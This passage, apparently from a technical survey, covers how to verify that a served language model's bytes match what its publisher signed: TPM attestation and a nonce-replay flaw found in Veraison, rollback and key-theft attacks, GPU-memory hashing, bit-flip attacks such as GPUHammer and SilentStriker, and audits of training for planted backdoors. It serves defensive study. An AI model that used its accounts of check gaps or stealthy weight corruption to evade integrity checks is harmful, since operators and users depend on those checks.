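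Updates are the main difficulty. A technician has to visit to rewrite memory with a switch, and fuses can't be rewritten at all, so this method is a poor fit for a model that changes every month. A common compromise is to store the digest of the publisher's public key instead of the root. The publisher can then sign new roots whenever necessary, and the attacker still can't substitute another key.

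Fisa treats signed manifests and protected storage for the model as separate requirements. A signature shows who approved the bytes, but someone could still replace the file after the check, before the program loads it.

### Measured boot

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that holds keys and a small set of registers. Software can't write a chosen value into these registers. It can only extend them, by the rule

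new register = H(old register || measurement),

where H is a hash function and the measurement is usually the digest of a program or file. The result depends on every measurement so far and on their order.

In a measured boot, each program hashes the next one and extends a register before starting it. Suppose a server uses SHA-256 and one register for everything, which starts as 32 zero bytes. The steps are:

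r0 = 32 zero bytes

r1 = H(r0 || digest of the firmware)

r2 = H(r1 || digest of the bootloader)

r3 = H(r2 || digest of the operating-system kernel)

r4 = H(r3 || digest of the verifying program)

r5 = H(r4 || root value of the model)

The firmware starts the machine, the bootloader loads the kernel, and the kernel runs the verifying program. That program hashes the 16 billion bytes of parameters and the other files, computes the root value, and extends the register with it.

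Suppose an attacker has replaced the kernel. The bootloader hashes the false kernel before running it, so r3 is wrong. Once the false kernel is running, it can send the chip any measurement, including the approved root. But it can't feasibly reach the expected r5 from the wrong r3, because that would require finding an input that hashes to that exact value. Restarting the machine resets the register, but the measurements then begin again from the firmware.

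Nothing measures the first code that runs, so it has to sit in memory that attackers can't rewrite, and everyone who relies on the register has to trust it. An attacker must therefore compromise this code, break into the chip, or find a flaw in an approved program that lets them take control after the program has been measured.

The register also identifies the verifying program but doesn't show that the program works. A server that ran an approved copy of the signing tool with the exit-code bug would have had the expected r4. Extending the register with the root the program computed is safer than extending it with a yes or no, because a wrong root then remains visible even if the program accepts it.

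Measured boot records what the machine loads but does not stop it from starting with a false kernel or the wrong model. Somebody has to compare the root that the machine measured and stored in the register with the expected value. That value has to come from elsewhere, usually from a signed statement in which the publisher or operator approves a particular root.

Updating the model changes the expected register value, as does updating the firmware or the kernel in the single-register example. An operator who forgets to revise the expected value will reject healthy machines. Separate registers help. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) used one each for the firmware, the bootloader and the kernel, and a fourth for the data the experiment was meant to protect.

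### Remote attestation and the fresh nonce

A remote user can't read the register directly, and software on the server could misreport its contents. The chip therefore signs the register values with a key that never leaves the chip. The signed result is called a quote, and the whole procedure is called remote attestation.

The remote verifier sends the chip a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip hashes the selected registers together and signs the result along with the nonce. The verifier then checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that the registers have the expected values. It relies on the manufacturer to vouch for the keys of genuine chips.

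Without the nonce, an operator could start the server with the approved model, request a quote and save it, then restart the server with a cheaper or altered model and send the saved quote to anyone who asks. The quote's signature would be genuine and its register values correct, but they would describe the machine before the restart. A fresh nonce prevents this because the old quote contains a different number.

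The nonce check is easy to forget. Sokolov found that one of the TPM schemes in Project Veraison, an open-source reference implementation of an attestation verifier, checked only the signature and the registers and never compared the nonces. The surrounding software sent a nonce for each session and copied it into the final report, so the report looked as if the nonce had been checked.

Sokolov tested the scheme with a record of an action by an AI agent. The software put the digest of the record's outcome into the fourth register and requested a quote. Veraison accepted the correct quote and rejected both a quote for a different outcome and one with a single altered byte. But it accepted an old quote in a new session. Sokolov then added one line of code to extract the nonce from the quote and a rule to compare it with the expected nonce. After these changes, Veraison accepted the quote in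 its own session and rejected it in a later one.

The other TPM scheme in Veraison also fails to compare the nonces, although Sokolov established this only by reading the source code. All three schemes that Sokolov examined for other kinds of hardware do compare them. The problem seems to arise because the framework leaves the comparison to each scheme, and the two TPM schemes omit it.

Sokolov used an emulated TPM, a program that imitates the chip, so the experiment didn't test how well a physical chip protects its keys. That hardly weakens the finding, because the missing comparison was in the verifier, which would have treated a quote from a real chip the same way. But the flaw was in reference code, and Sokolov doesn't report an attack on any live service. Sokolov informed the project on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change that extracts the nonce and adds tests for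 replay. A maintainer approved it, but it didn't include the rule that does the comparison.

### Attesting a model inside protected memory

Some processors go further than a TPM and run programs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected region whose memory the operating system can't read or change. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, run language models in such a region so that several parties can put questions to private documents without trusting the server. For the model, the environment produces the attestation

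σ = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce),

with a signing key that the hardware protects. Duddu and He tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about the size of the example model, on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU.

Each answer has its own attestation. The software hashes together the system prompt, the output, and the attestations of the input and the model, and signs this hash along with the nonce. A user can then check that this model produced this answer from this input.

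Requesting a new hardware signature for every answer would be slow, so the environment creates its own signing key at the start. The hardware attests to that key once, and the environment uses it to sign everything afterwards. If several parties ask questions at the same time, the software can arrange their results in a Merkle tree and sign only the top digest. With four parties, each receives two other digests and can check its own result without seeing anyone else's.

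The software hashes the weights once, at startup, and reuses that hash for every answer. A fresh nonce therefore shows that the signature is new, but the signed hash may be days old. Whether the weights are still the same depends on how well the environment protects its memory. The formula also covers only the weights. To commit to the tokenizer and chat template too, the environment should sign the root of a full manifest.

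Users of this design trust the hardware makers. Duddu and He also exclude side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from timing, power use or similar traces. This exclusion matters because an attacker who extracted the attestation key could sign any digest.

Attestation also requires trust in the software that reads the evidence. Each kind of hardware produces evidence in its own format, so a verifier needs a separate code module for each. Trustee, an open-source verifier, has 11 of these modules. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that a flaw in one could compromise the checks for all the others.

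In this design, the machine under examination supplies the program that reads its evidence, or names one for the verifier to download. The verifier runs the program in an isolated sandbox and adds the program's digest and its signer's key to the result. This is safe only if the verifier's policy accepts particular digests or signers and ignores the program's description of itself. Somebody then has to approve the program's digest, as with other files. In tests, the design added no delay for two kinds of Intel hardware and less than 3 milliseconds for AMD's.

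### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose version 1 of the example model has a chat template that leaks private data, and the publisher replaces it with version 2. An attacker who controls the download site can still offer version 1 as the current version. This rollback attack passes every check described so far because version 1 still has a genuine signature.

Signing may completely eliminate the risk of a malicious distributor altering the model, as CoSAI says, but the distributor can still choose which signed version to deliver. A transparency log doesn't prevent a distributor from delivering an outdated version 1, because version 1 is in the log. Short-lived certificates don't prevent it either, since Sigstore deliberately keeps signatures valid after the certificate expires.

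Users can reject version 1 only if they have signed information about which version is current. OMS doesn't require this information, though NVIDIA mentions the version as an example of optional data the format could carry.

The simplest protection is a counter. The publisher signs a short statement that gives the root value and a version number, and raises the number with every release. The user's software stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. The software has to keep this number somewhere safe, because an attacker who can reset it can also bring back version 1. If version 6 turns out to be worse than version 5, the publisher can release the version 5 files again as version 7, with the same root value and a new statement.

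A counter doesn't protect a new user, who has no earlier number to compare it with. To protect new users, the publisher can sign a new statement every week and make each one expire after a week. An attacker can then offer an old version for at most a week after the publisher last signed a statement naming it. But users need a correct clock, and they will reject a good model if the publisher's signing system fails for more than a week.

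The publisher can also revoke version 1 by adding its root to a signed list of versions that nobody should accept. Revocation works quickly and can target a single bad release, but an attacker who controls the user's connection can withhold the new list. The list therefore needs an expiry date as well, and the software has to stop if it can't get a current list.

TrustMee has to prevent rollback, in which an attacker substitutes an older verification program. A policy that accepts only one exact digest prevents this, but the operator must edit the policy for every update. A policy that accepts any program from a certain signer needs no edits, but it also accepts old programs with known flaws. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues therefore put an expiry date in each signature and recommend checking for revocation. The choice between approving a digest and approving a signer also applies to models,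 and a hospital that changes its model twice a year may well prefer to approve each digest by hand.

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for software updates that combines these protections. A publisher maintains four kinds of signed file. A root file lists the keys that users should accept for each purpose. A targets file lists the digests of the downloads. A snapshot file gives the current version numbers of the other lists, so an attacker can't combine an old list with a new one. A timestamp file, which expires soonest, identifies the current snapshot. Every file has a version number and an expiry date, and the user's software rejects any version of a file that is older than one it has already seen.

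Model-signing tools already use TUF to keep a signing service's keys current. For example, securesign's *Model Transparency*, a modified version of the OMS tool, uses it for organisations that run their own Sigstore service. The user installs a first root file, and TUF then handles updates and key changes. This does not protect the models from rollback. To do that, a publisher would also have to list the models' root values in a targets file.

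### Stolen keys and recovery

A signature does not protect against changes made before signing. By most public accounts, the attackers in the SolarWinds incident of 2020 got into the company's build system and inserted their code before the company signed the software, so short-lived certificates would have made no difference. Similarly, an intruder could change a model's parameters on the training server before the publisher signs them. CoSAI cites SolarWinds as an example of a different risk, that attackers can use a leaked signing key to sign malicious files.

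Private keys can still be stolen, but special hardware reduces the risk. The OMS tool can sign with a device that holds the private key and never releases it, so a thief can't copy the key. An intruder on the connected computer may still be able to make the device sign files. The publisher can stop this by disconnecting the device or shutting the intruder out, but that doesn't undo signatures already made.

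If the signing key is stolen, the publisher has to give users a new key and tell them to stop accepting the old one. A message signed with the old key isn't enough, because the thief could sign a similar message that names the thief's own key as the replacement. The new key has to reach users by a route that doesn't depend on the old key, such as an update to the verifying software.

The theft also makes older signatures unreliable, because the thief can backdate a forged signature and users can't tell it from a genuine one made before the theft. The publisher has to sign every good model again. This is quick if the publisher has a reliable record of the root values, since a new signature doesn't require rehashing 16 billion bytes. Without such a record, the publisher has to find copies that the thief can't have altered and hash those.

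A transparency log makes recovery easier because it records when each signature appeared. If a thief took over a publisher's account on 3 May, users can keep accepting signatures from before that date. After regaining control of the account, the publisher searches the log for every later use of its identity and revokes the roots it didn't sign. If the certificate authority was compromised, the damage is much wider because the attacker could have obtained certificates in the name of any publisher.

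TUF limits the damage from a stolen key by dividing authority among several keys. A publisher might have five root keys in different places and require signatures from three of them. A thief with two keys can't sign a valid root file, and the publisher can issue a new one that replaces both keys. Users accept the new file only if enough of the old keys and enough of the new keys have signed it, so they can verify the change without outside help. If the thief has three keys, this no longer works, and the publisher has to distribute a new root file some other way. The key that signs the timestamp file has to be online all the time, so it is easier to steal. It can't approve new files, so a thief who has only this key can hide updates but can't introduce a false model.

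For attestation hardware, recovery from a leaked key depends on the manufacturer. If someone extracts one chip's key, the manufacturer can revoke that chip's certificate, and verifiers that check for revocation will reject its quotes. If the manufacturer's signing key leaks, an attacker can create certificates for chips that don't exist, and verifiers can no longer rely on any certificate under that key. Owners of genuine servers would then need new certificates from the manufacturer, or new hardware if their chips can't accept them.

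## Checking digests at loading and in memory

An operator with a trusted root value still has to decide when to compare it with the model. The example model exists first as a download, then as files on the server's disk, then as a copy in main memory, and then as tensors in GPU memory. Any of these copies can be corrupted even if the previous one is intact. A match therefore shows only that the hashed copy was intact when the software hashed it.

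### Four times to check

| When the software hashes | Changes it catches | Interval it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| After download | Damage in transfer, substitution at the hub or on the network | From the download until the server loads the model, possibly months |
| Before each loading | Also disk faults and replaced or outdated files on the server | From the hashing until the loading program has read the files, usually seconds or minutes |
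| In GPU memory, after loading | Also errors and substitutions during loading | From the check until the server restarts, possibly weeks |
| In GPU memory, at intervals | Also memory faults and alterations during service | At most the time between two checks |

Later checks catch more, but they can't replace earlier ones. A malicious file can run code during loading, before the tensors in GPU memory are hashed. The tokenizer, chat template and configuration normally stay in main memory, so a check of GPU memory doesn't cover them. Early checks also make faults easier to trace. If the files fail a check right after the download, the operator can suspect the network or the hub. Without earlier checks, a mismatch found in GPU memory could have arisen at any step.

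Checking a model in GPU memory also requires reference digests that match its layout there. Serving programs often rearrange a model while loading it, for instance by joining several matrices into one or splitting a matrix between two GPUs. The parameters are still correct, but the blocks no longer match the digests in the publisher's tree. The operator then has to load a verified copy in the same way on a trusted machine and record the digests of the result.

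### The gap between checking a file and using it

Suppose the verifying program opens the example model's parameter file, hashes it, finds the right digest and closes it. The loading program then opens the file of the same name. If somebody has replaced the file in between, the server runs the replacement even though the original passed the check. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. It can also happen without an attacker, if a scheduled job that updates models swaps the file between the check and the load.

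The gap can be long because many loading programs map the file into memory, which means the operating system fetches each part from disk only when the program first needs it. A change to the file can therefore reach the model some time after loading has begun.

An operator can close this gap by having the software read the file only once. The software reads all 16 billion bytes into private memory, hashes that copy and builds the model from it. The server needs enough main memory to hold the whole file. On a server with less memory, the software can copy the files to a folder that only its own account can change, and check them there. This protects the files from careless jobs and ordinary intruders, but not from administrators, who can override the folder's permissions.

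### A working case: INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model with 32 billion parameters partly on volunteers' computers. The volunteers' machines, called inference workers, run a recent version of the model on maths and programming problems and send their answers to a central cluster, which uses them to update the parameters. Each worker therefore repeatedly needs a new copy of the model. Each copy was 62 GB, and sending it to all the workers took 14 minutes on average.

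The cluster hashes each new checkpoint with SHA-256 and passes the digest and the checkpoint to a group of relay servers. A worker downloads the checkpoint in pieces, called shards, from several relays, joins them and hashes the whole file. If the result doesn't match the original digest, the worker discards the file and moves on to the next checkpoint, because the old one would probably be out of date before a second download finished.

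Hashing the assembled file catches missing, repeated and misplaced shards as well as damaged ones, but a single bad shard makes the worker throw away all 62 GB. An ordered list of shard digests would let the worker fetch only that shard again, perhaps quickly enough to still use the checkpoint. Jaghouar and colleagues considered checking shards because it would have let workers safely pass them to one another. They decided against it, mainly because workers exchanging shards would see each other's network addresses and could attack one another.

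Instead, they rely on trusted relays. They need to trust the relays unless the cluster signs the digest, because the digest reaches the worker through the same relays as the model.

The check protects honest workers, who risk a penalty if they submit answers from the wrong parameters. It can't assure the cluster that a worker is honest, because the machine's owner can skip the check, or pass it and then run a smaller model to save money. To detect this, the project uses a separate method, TOPLOC, in which the worker records compact summaries of the model's internal numbers as it writes each answer. A trusted validator recomputes those numbers with the right parameters and compares them. Recording the summaries slows a worker by only about 1%, and validation can be up to 100 times faster than writing the answers.

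### Hashing in GPU memory

In INTELLECT-2, a worker's parameters can still change after they are checked and before they reach the GPU. Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to hash the tensors once they are in GPU memory. They also chose this design because NVIDIA's GPUDirect can move a model from storage straight into GPU memory, so a check on the main processor (CPU) would require a second copy of the data that the server doesn't otherwise need.

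Hashing on a GPU divides the work among thousands of small processing units. In Sentry, each thread hashes one block, and a second program then combines the digests into a Merkle tree. PyTorch, the software that loads the model, complicates this by placing each tensor wherever memory is free, which scatters the blocks.

Sentry can hash tensors scattered across memory in three ways. The coalesced version first copies all the tensors into one continuous area, which doubles the memory required. The per-layer version builds a separate tree for each layer and is usually the slowest. The in-place version uses a table of addresses to find each block without moving it. For GPT2-XL, the largest model tested, the in-place version needed 54 MB of extra memory and the coalesced version needed more than 8,600 MB. If a model nearly fills the GPU, the server can only use a method that leaves the tensors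 where they are.

Gan and Ghodsi ran their main tests on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory. They used two image-recognition networks, ResNet152 and VGG19, and three language models, BERT, GPT2 and GPT2-XL. The five models range from 60 million to 1.6 billion parameters. For comparison, they hashed the same models the way Sigstore does, with Python's hashlib library, on a 64-core AMD Threadripper CPU. In-place Merkle hashing was between 11 (GPT2 with SHA-256) and 269 (GPT2-XL with SHA3, a newer hash function) times faster. The gain was smaller for SHA-256 because modern CPUs have special instructions for it.

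Part of the speedup comes from using a tree. The Sigstore baseline passes the whole model through one sequential hash, which can use only one of the 64 cores, so a CPU program that hashed blocks on all the cores would recover some of the difference. The comparison is fair for somebody who runs the standard tool today, but it doesn't show that a CPU has to be 269 times slower.

For an operator, the hashing time matters more than the speedup. According to Gan and Ghodsi, hashing GPT2-XL on the CPU takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. If the 26 seconds are for SHA3, a 269-fold speedup would cut this to about a tenth of a second. That is 11 to 15 milliseconds per gigabyte, depending on whether the model's size is taken as the 8.6 GB in the paper's table or calculated at 4 bytes per parameter. At the same rate, the example model would take about a fifth of a second. This extrapolates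 to a model five times as large as any tested, but nothing in the method suggests that larger models would take more time per gigabyte. Signing the result took another 9 milliseconds.

Sentry also gave identical digests on three other NVIDIA GPUs. On the A100, a data-centre GPU, hashing GPT2-XL in place with SHA-256 was 52 times faster than on the CPU. The researchers ran GPUDirect in a compatibility mode that still sends data through CPU memory, so they didn't test the full direct path from storage to GPU.

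The design assumes an honest verifier: the user's machine runs the genuine checking program and reports its result accurately. If an intruder controls the server, the program may print a match regardless of what the GPU holds. The threat model also covers only tampering before loading. An operator can rerun the program later to look for changes in memory, but the paper does not claim to protect against them.

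### Intel Labs' framework

Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, also hash models on the GPU, and they want hardware to protect the verifying program itself. Their paper mixes working software, projections, and features that depend on future chips.

The paper lists GPU hashing, faster verification and a connection to PyTorch as available now. The hashing code runs on Intel's Xe graphics processors. The paper reports scaling results as trends rather than timings. Speed rises almost in proportion to the number of models in a batch until the GPU is fully busy, typically at 100 to 1,000 models, so hashing one large model may use only a small part of the GPU. According to the paper, high-end GPUs have 48 to 80 GB of memory, so 100 models of 1 GB each wouldn't fit at once.

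The framework does not yet have hardware attestation of the check or protection of the verifying program against tampering. Both are waiting on TDX Connect, an extension of Intel's protected virtual machines that would include the GPU in the protected region. Once they exist, a remote user could get evidence that the genuine program hashed the tensors in GPU memory. Until then, the framework needs an honest verifier as much as Sentry does.

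Spoczynski and Melara claim "sub-millisecond latency per gigabyte". This would mean hashing more than 1,000 GB per second, which conflicts with their own evaluation. They put the connection between main memory and the GPU at 32 GB per second, so moving a gigabyte across takes about 31 milliseconds. If the model is already in GPU memory, the best GPUs can read a gigabyte in a third of a millisecond, based on the paper's figure of 3,000 GB per second. But SHA-256 also puts every 64 bytes through 64 rounds of arithmetic, so reading the data is only part of the work. In their conclusion, they write that checking 100 GB now takes seconds. Even a single second would be 10 milliseconds per gigabyte, close to the rate that follows from Sentry's measurements. The sub-millisecond figure looks like a theoretical limit on reading memory.

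The paper also understates the CPU's speed, judging by its own figures. It says hashing 100 GB with SHA-256 on a CPU can take several minutes. Elsewhere it estimates 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models averaging 50 GB, which is 18 to 36 seconds per model, or about a minute for 100 GB. At that rate, a CPU would check the example model in 6 to 12 seconds. Many operators could accept that delay each time a server starts, and the check needs no special software.

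Spoczynski and Melara's sample code leaves a gap between checking the model and using it, although they say that hashing on the GPU eliminates this gap. The code reads the model file, hashes the data on the GPU, and then calls PyTorch's loading function with the file's name. PyTorch reads the file from disk again, into CPU memory, so the model uses a different copy of the data from the one the GPU hashed. The sample also marks the model as verified without comparing the digest with anything, unless the caller supplies the signers' keys. The printed code therefore gives little protection, though the paper shows only the main parts of the program and the full version may do better.

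### Bits that change in memory

Parameters can change in memory even after they load correctly. Cosmic radiation, electrical interference and failing chips occasionally flip a bit. Researchers have also shown that a hostile program can sometimes flip bits in memory that belongs to other programs. The files on disk still match their digests in all these cases, so only checking the memory can reveal the damage, and reloading the model repairs it.

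In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first deliberate bit flips of this kind in the memory of a separate graphics card, the same A6000 model that Gan and Ghodsi used. They measured the effect on five image-recognition networks with 16-bit parameters. Flipping one bit, the top bit of a parameter's exponent, reduced average accuracy from 71.26% to 0.08%, which is no better than guessing among the 1,000 categories in the test. Changing that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary parameter by 65,536. Flips in the lower-order part of a number reduced average accuracy only to 71.24%.

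The large losses are the worst results from 50 attempts on each network, with the flip hitting a different parameter each time. The most damaging of eight attempts removed, on average, more than 99% of the original accuracy, so the researchers didn't need rare luck. But the attacker's program had to share the GPU with the victim's, and error correction had to be off. The researchers found no flips on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080, and couldn't establish why.

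Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data and uses them to repair a single flipped bit. Lin and colleagues say it would stop their attack. On the A6000, ECC is optional. It takes up 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Newer GPUs such as the H100 have error correction built into the memory chips. ECC can fail if more than two bits flip within the same small group, because it may then change the data to a wrong value. Some cloud services also let customers switch ECC off, so an operator should check the setting before relying on it.

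Digests are still needed when memory has ECC. If a faulty or malicious program writes a wrong parameter in the normal way, the hardware computes correct check bits for the wrong number. The memory is working properly, so only a comparison with the approved digest will show that the model has been altered.

### The cost of a full scan

A network that suddenly gets everything wrong is easy to notice. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) looks for bit flips that make a language model wrong but leave it fluent. It assumes an attacker who can flip chosen bits, which is a much stronger ability than being limited to the eight flips that Lin and colleagues found in the memory they examined. In an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 50 flips reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 65.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4o's rating of how natural the answers sounded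 fell only from 66 to 61 or 63 out of 100 (the paper gives both numbers). When asked for the tallest mountain in the world, the damaged model named Mauna Kea in a well-formed sentence.

The earlier GenBFA attack needs only three bit flips to reduce a model to gibberish, which anybody would notice. SilentStriker's flips cause errors that could pass for the ordinary mistakes of a mediocre model, so checking the output for nonsense won't catch them. A digest of the parameters would change in both cases. Xu and colleagues dismiss digest checks, saying that scanning billions of parameters is "prohibitively expensive", but they give no measurements to support this.

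On a GPU like the one in Sentry's tests, the claim is wrong. The 8-bit model occupies about 8 GB, which would take around a tenth of a second to hash. The example model has twice as many bytes, so a full scan once a minute would use less than half a percent of the GPU's time. The scan might briefly delay a reply, but generating each token already requires reading nearly all the model's parameters, so one more read for a check adds little work.

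Xu and colleagues focus on small devices, such as phones, with little computing power and no ECC, and the objection is stronger for these. But even on a device 100 times slower than the A6000, scanning the 8 GB would take about 10 seconds, or 0.3% of the device's time if done once an hour. The battery use and the pause might be a nuisance, and an hour is a long time for a damaged model to keep answering. These problems are reasons to choose the interval carefully and to scan when the device is idle, rather than to give up on hashing.

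### Checking a sample of the blocks

A device that can't afford a full scan can hash some of the blocks, chosen at random. Let N be the number of blocks, k the number that somebody has altered and m the number that the software picks. There are C(N, m) ways to choose m blocks out of N. The software misses the alteration only if all m come from the N − k good blocks, and there are C(N − k, m) ways for that to happen. Every choice is equally likely, so the probability of finding at least one altered block is

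P = 1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m).

The example model has 1,953,125 blocks, and a 1% sample contains 19,531 of them, or 160 MB of data. If one block is wrong, the formula reduces to m/N, and the software finds it 1% of the time. If k blocks are wrong, the software misses each one about 99% of the time, and the probability that it misses all of them is close to 0.99^k.

| Altered blocks | Chance that a 1% sample finds at least one |
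|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

Sampling is therefore good at finding widespread changes, such as a wrong version or a fine-tuned model, but poor at finding small ones. SilentStriker's 50 flips would escape a 1% sample about 60% of the time even if each were in a different block. The chance of detection depends on how many blocks are altered, not how many parameters. One block of the example model holds 4,096 parameters, and an attacker who changed all of them would still have a 99% chance of escaping the check.

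Repeating the check helps, especially if the software checks every block once before rechecking any. Suppose it checks 1% of the blocks every minute. If it draws a new random sample each time, it has a 63% chance of finding one altered block within 100 minutes. If it instead shuffles the list of blocks once and works through it, it will cover the whole model in about 100 minutes with the same amount of hashing, and it is certain to find the block if the change is still there. The software should reshuffle after each pass and keep the order secret, because an attacker who knew which blocks came next could restore them before they were checked.

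The device also needs trusted digests for the blocks it picks. It can keep the full 62.5 MB list or fetch an inclusion proof for each block, about 13 MB in total for a 1% sample.

### Running the model to check its memory

Software can check the parameters without hashing them by using them in a fixed calculation and seeing whether the result has changed. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) does this with a test vector, a fixed input of around 200 tokens. When the operator installs the model, LM-Fix runs the test vector and stores the numbers that the final layer produces just before the model picks a token. Later it runs the same input again and treats any difference from the stored numbers as a fault. Unlike a semantic check, this comparison does not assess whether the output makes sense.

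This works because nearly every parameter takes part in the calculation, and errors in one layer carry into the next. In tests with randomly flipped bits, LM-Fix detected more than 94% of single flips and nearly 100% of multiple flips. On a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion 8-bit parameters, it detected over 97% of about 500,000 single flips. By default, the check runs after the model writes each reply and before the user receives it. This added about 1% to 7.7% to the running time.

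Some flips go undetected because the change is too small to survive rounding. Others may go undetected because the test vector doesn't use the parameter. A language model has a table with a row of parameters for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 rows, and an input of 200 tokens uses at most 200 of them. In models that don't use the same table again to produce their output, a flip in any other row would leave the test result unchanged. An attacker who knew the test vector could choose such a row, so the detection rate for random flips doesn't apply to flips an attacker chooses.

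Hashing would catch those flips, and it may take no longer than LM-Fix. At the rate implied by Sentry's measurements, hashing the small Llama model's 3 billion bytes would take about 40 milliseconds. That would add 1% to 8% to a reply time of between half a second and four seconds, nearly the same range as LM-Fix. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different GPUs. But LM-Fix also detects faults in the cache and in the arithmetic itself, which a hash of the parameters can't detect because they can occur while the parameters are intact.

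The exact comparison works only if the calculation gives the same numbers every time. Different GPUs, or different ways of dividing the work among them, can round differently and change the last digits, so INTELLECT-2's TOPLOC tolerates small differences between machines. An operator using LM-Fix would have to record new reference numbers after changing the hardware, or perhaps just the software, to avoid treating harmless rounding as a fault.

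Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that an operator could also run the test less often because deliberate bit flips take a long time to produce, citing about 30 hours for each section of GPU memory in the *GPUHammer* experiments. This is not very reassuring because the slow part is finding bits that will flip, which an attacker can do in advance. Once Lin and colleagues knew of such bits, they made 50 attempts on a network in about 30 minutes.

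When LM-Fix finds a fault, it tries to repair the model without reloading it. It clears the cache, repeats the test and, if the fault remains, compares each layer's output with stored values to find the damaged layer. Further tests narrow the damage down to particular rows and columns of a matrix, and the software then calculates the original parameters by solving linear equations with stored reference data. This data takes up 1.9% to 5% as much memory as the model and can be used to restore up to 50 parameters in each layer. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that the repair is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model. An operator who keeps the block digests can then hash the repaired blocks to check that every bit has been restored.

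## What a matching digest does not establish

Suppose the example model's manifest lists every file, the publisher has signed the root value, and an honest verifying program has hashed the tensors in GPU memory and found the expected digests. As long as nobody can find collisions in SHA-256, the matching digests prove that, at the moment of the check, the hashed data matched the data the publisher signed byte for byte.

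A matching digest is strong proof that a model's bytes are the ones the publisher signed, but it doesn't show how the model will behave. The publisher may have signed a model that already had a backdoor, or something unsigned may change the model's behaviour. The proof doesn't cover a quantized copy, because its bytes are different. A server can also run the right parameters incorrectly or offer them under the wrong name.

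### Faults from before the signature

With ordinary software, outsiders can sometimes catch tampering that happened before the publisher signed the file. If a program has a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. If the digest of an outsider's build differs from the publisher's, something other than the published source code went into the publisher's file.

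Cesarano and Monperrus argue that outsiders can't do this with a trained model. Training adds up enormous quantities of numbers, and the order of the additions can vary between runs depending on how the GPU schedules work. The order affects the result because of rounding. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 gives 256, because the format has no 257, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 gives 258. Such differences build up over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end with different parameters.

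An attacker who takes over a training cluster can plant a backdoor while the cluster's signing software still works normally and issues a valid record of the run. An outsider who repeats the training will get a different digest, but this doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the digests would differ even if the original run had been honest. SLSA and in-toto, two frameworks for signed records of how software was made, don't solve this, because users have to trust whoever issues the records. Cesarano and Monperrus compare the problem to the LiteLLM attack, in which the malicious release came from the project's legitimate build system, so valid signatures were no protection.

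Their argument holds for outsiders and whole training runs, but they go too far in calling training "inherently non-reproducible". Software can fix the order of the additions so that a single training step gives the same result each time on the same hardware, though this usually slows training. Outsiders can't repeat a large run mainly because they would need the same hardware and software, all the training data and the budget to train the model again. Even a perfect repetition would only rule out tampering with the computation. If the attacker had put poisoned examples in the training data, a rerun on the same data would reproduce the backdoor.

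Cesarano and Monperrus suggest hashing the inputs and outputs of every step that anyone can repeat, such as preparing the data, and using other kinds of evidence for the training. Researchers have proposed several ways to produce that evidence.

### Auditing a fine-tuning run

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a proprietary model. The customer supplies the data and settings but never sees the parameters. The provider could skip part of the training, use other data or plant a backdoor.

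The AFTUNE system divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers over a few training steps. The provider saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends digests of them to the customer. After the run, the customer picks some blocks to check. For each one, a trusted execution environment on the provider's side loads the saved numbers, compares them with the digests, repeats the calculation and compares the results with those on record. Each block starts from the numbers its neighbours ended with, so checking every block would check the whole run. The trusted execution environment only has to hold one block at a time, so the method works for models too large to fit inside it.

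For Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of the example model, recording increased training time by 18% to 36% and required 131 to 201 GB of storage for every 2,048 training examples. Checking one block took 21 to 76 seconds. Larger blocks reduced the overhead of recording but made each check slower.

The chance of catching a cheat follows the same formula as for sampling blocks of parameters in memory. If the provider has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, a customer who checks ten at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one. If it has tampered with only one, the chance is 1%. The customer can improve these chances by choosing blocks to suit the suspected attack. To look for undeclared training data, for example, the customer can check the block where the data enters the model at each step. The provider must send all the digests before it learns which blocks the customer will check.

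A successful audit is good evidence that the provider trained the agreed model on the agreed data with the agreed settings. The customer still has to trust the hardware and the base model's digest, which the provider publishes at the start. A backdoor already in the base model would therefore pass the audit, as would poisoned examples in the customer's own data.

### Certifying training from the start

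*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) starts from the model's initial parameters, so nobody has to trust an earlier model. Its main purpose is to let researchers prove claims about their training data, such as that a model never saw the questions it was later tested on.

At every training step, their software adds a record to a signed chain. The record commits to the data for that step and to the parameters and optimizer state before and after it. The optimizer is the program that adjusts the parameters. The software also replays a random sample of the steps, 1% in the tests, to check that the declared procedure gives the recorded result.

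Hashing all the parameters at every step would slow the training down. The software instead multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed, much narrower matrix Q, and hashes the product:

summary = HASH(θ × Q)

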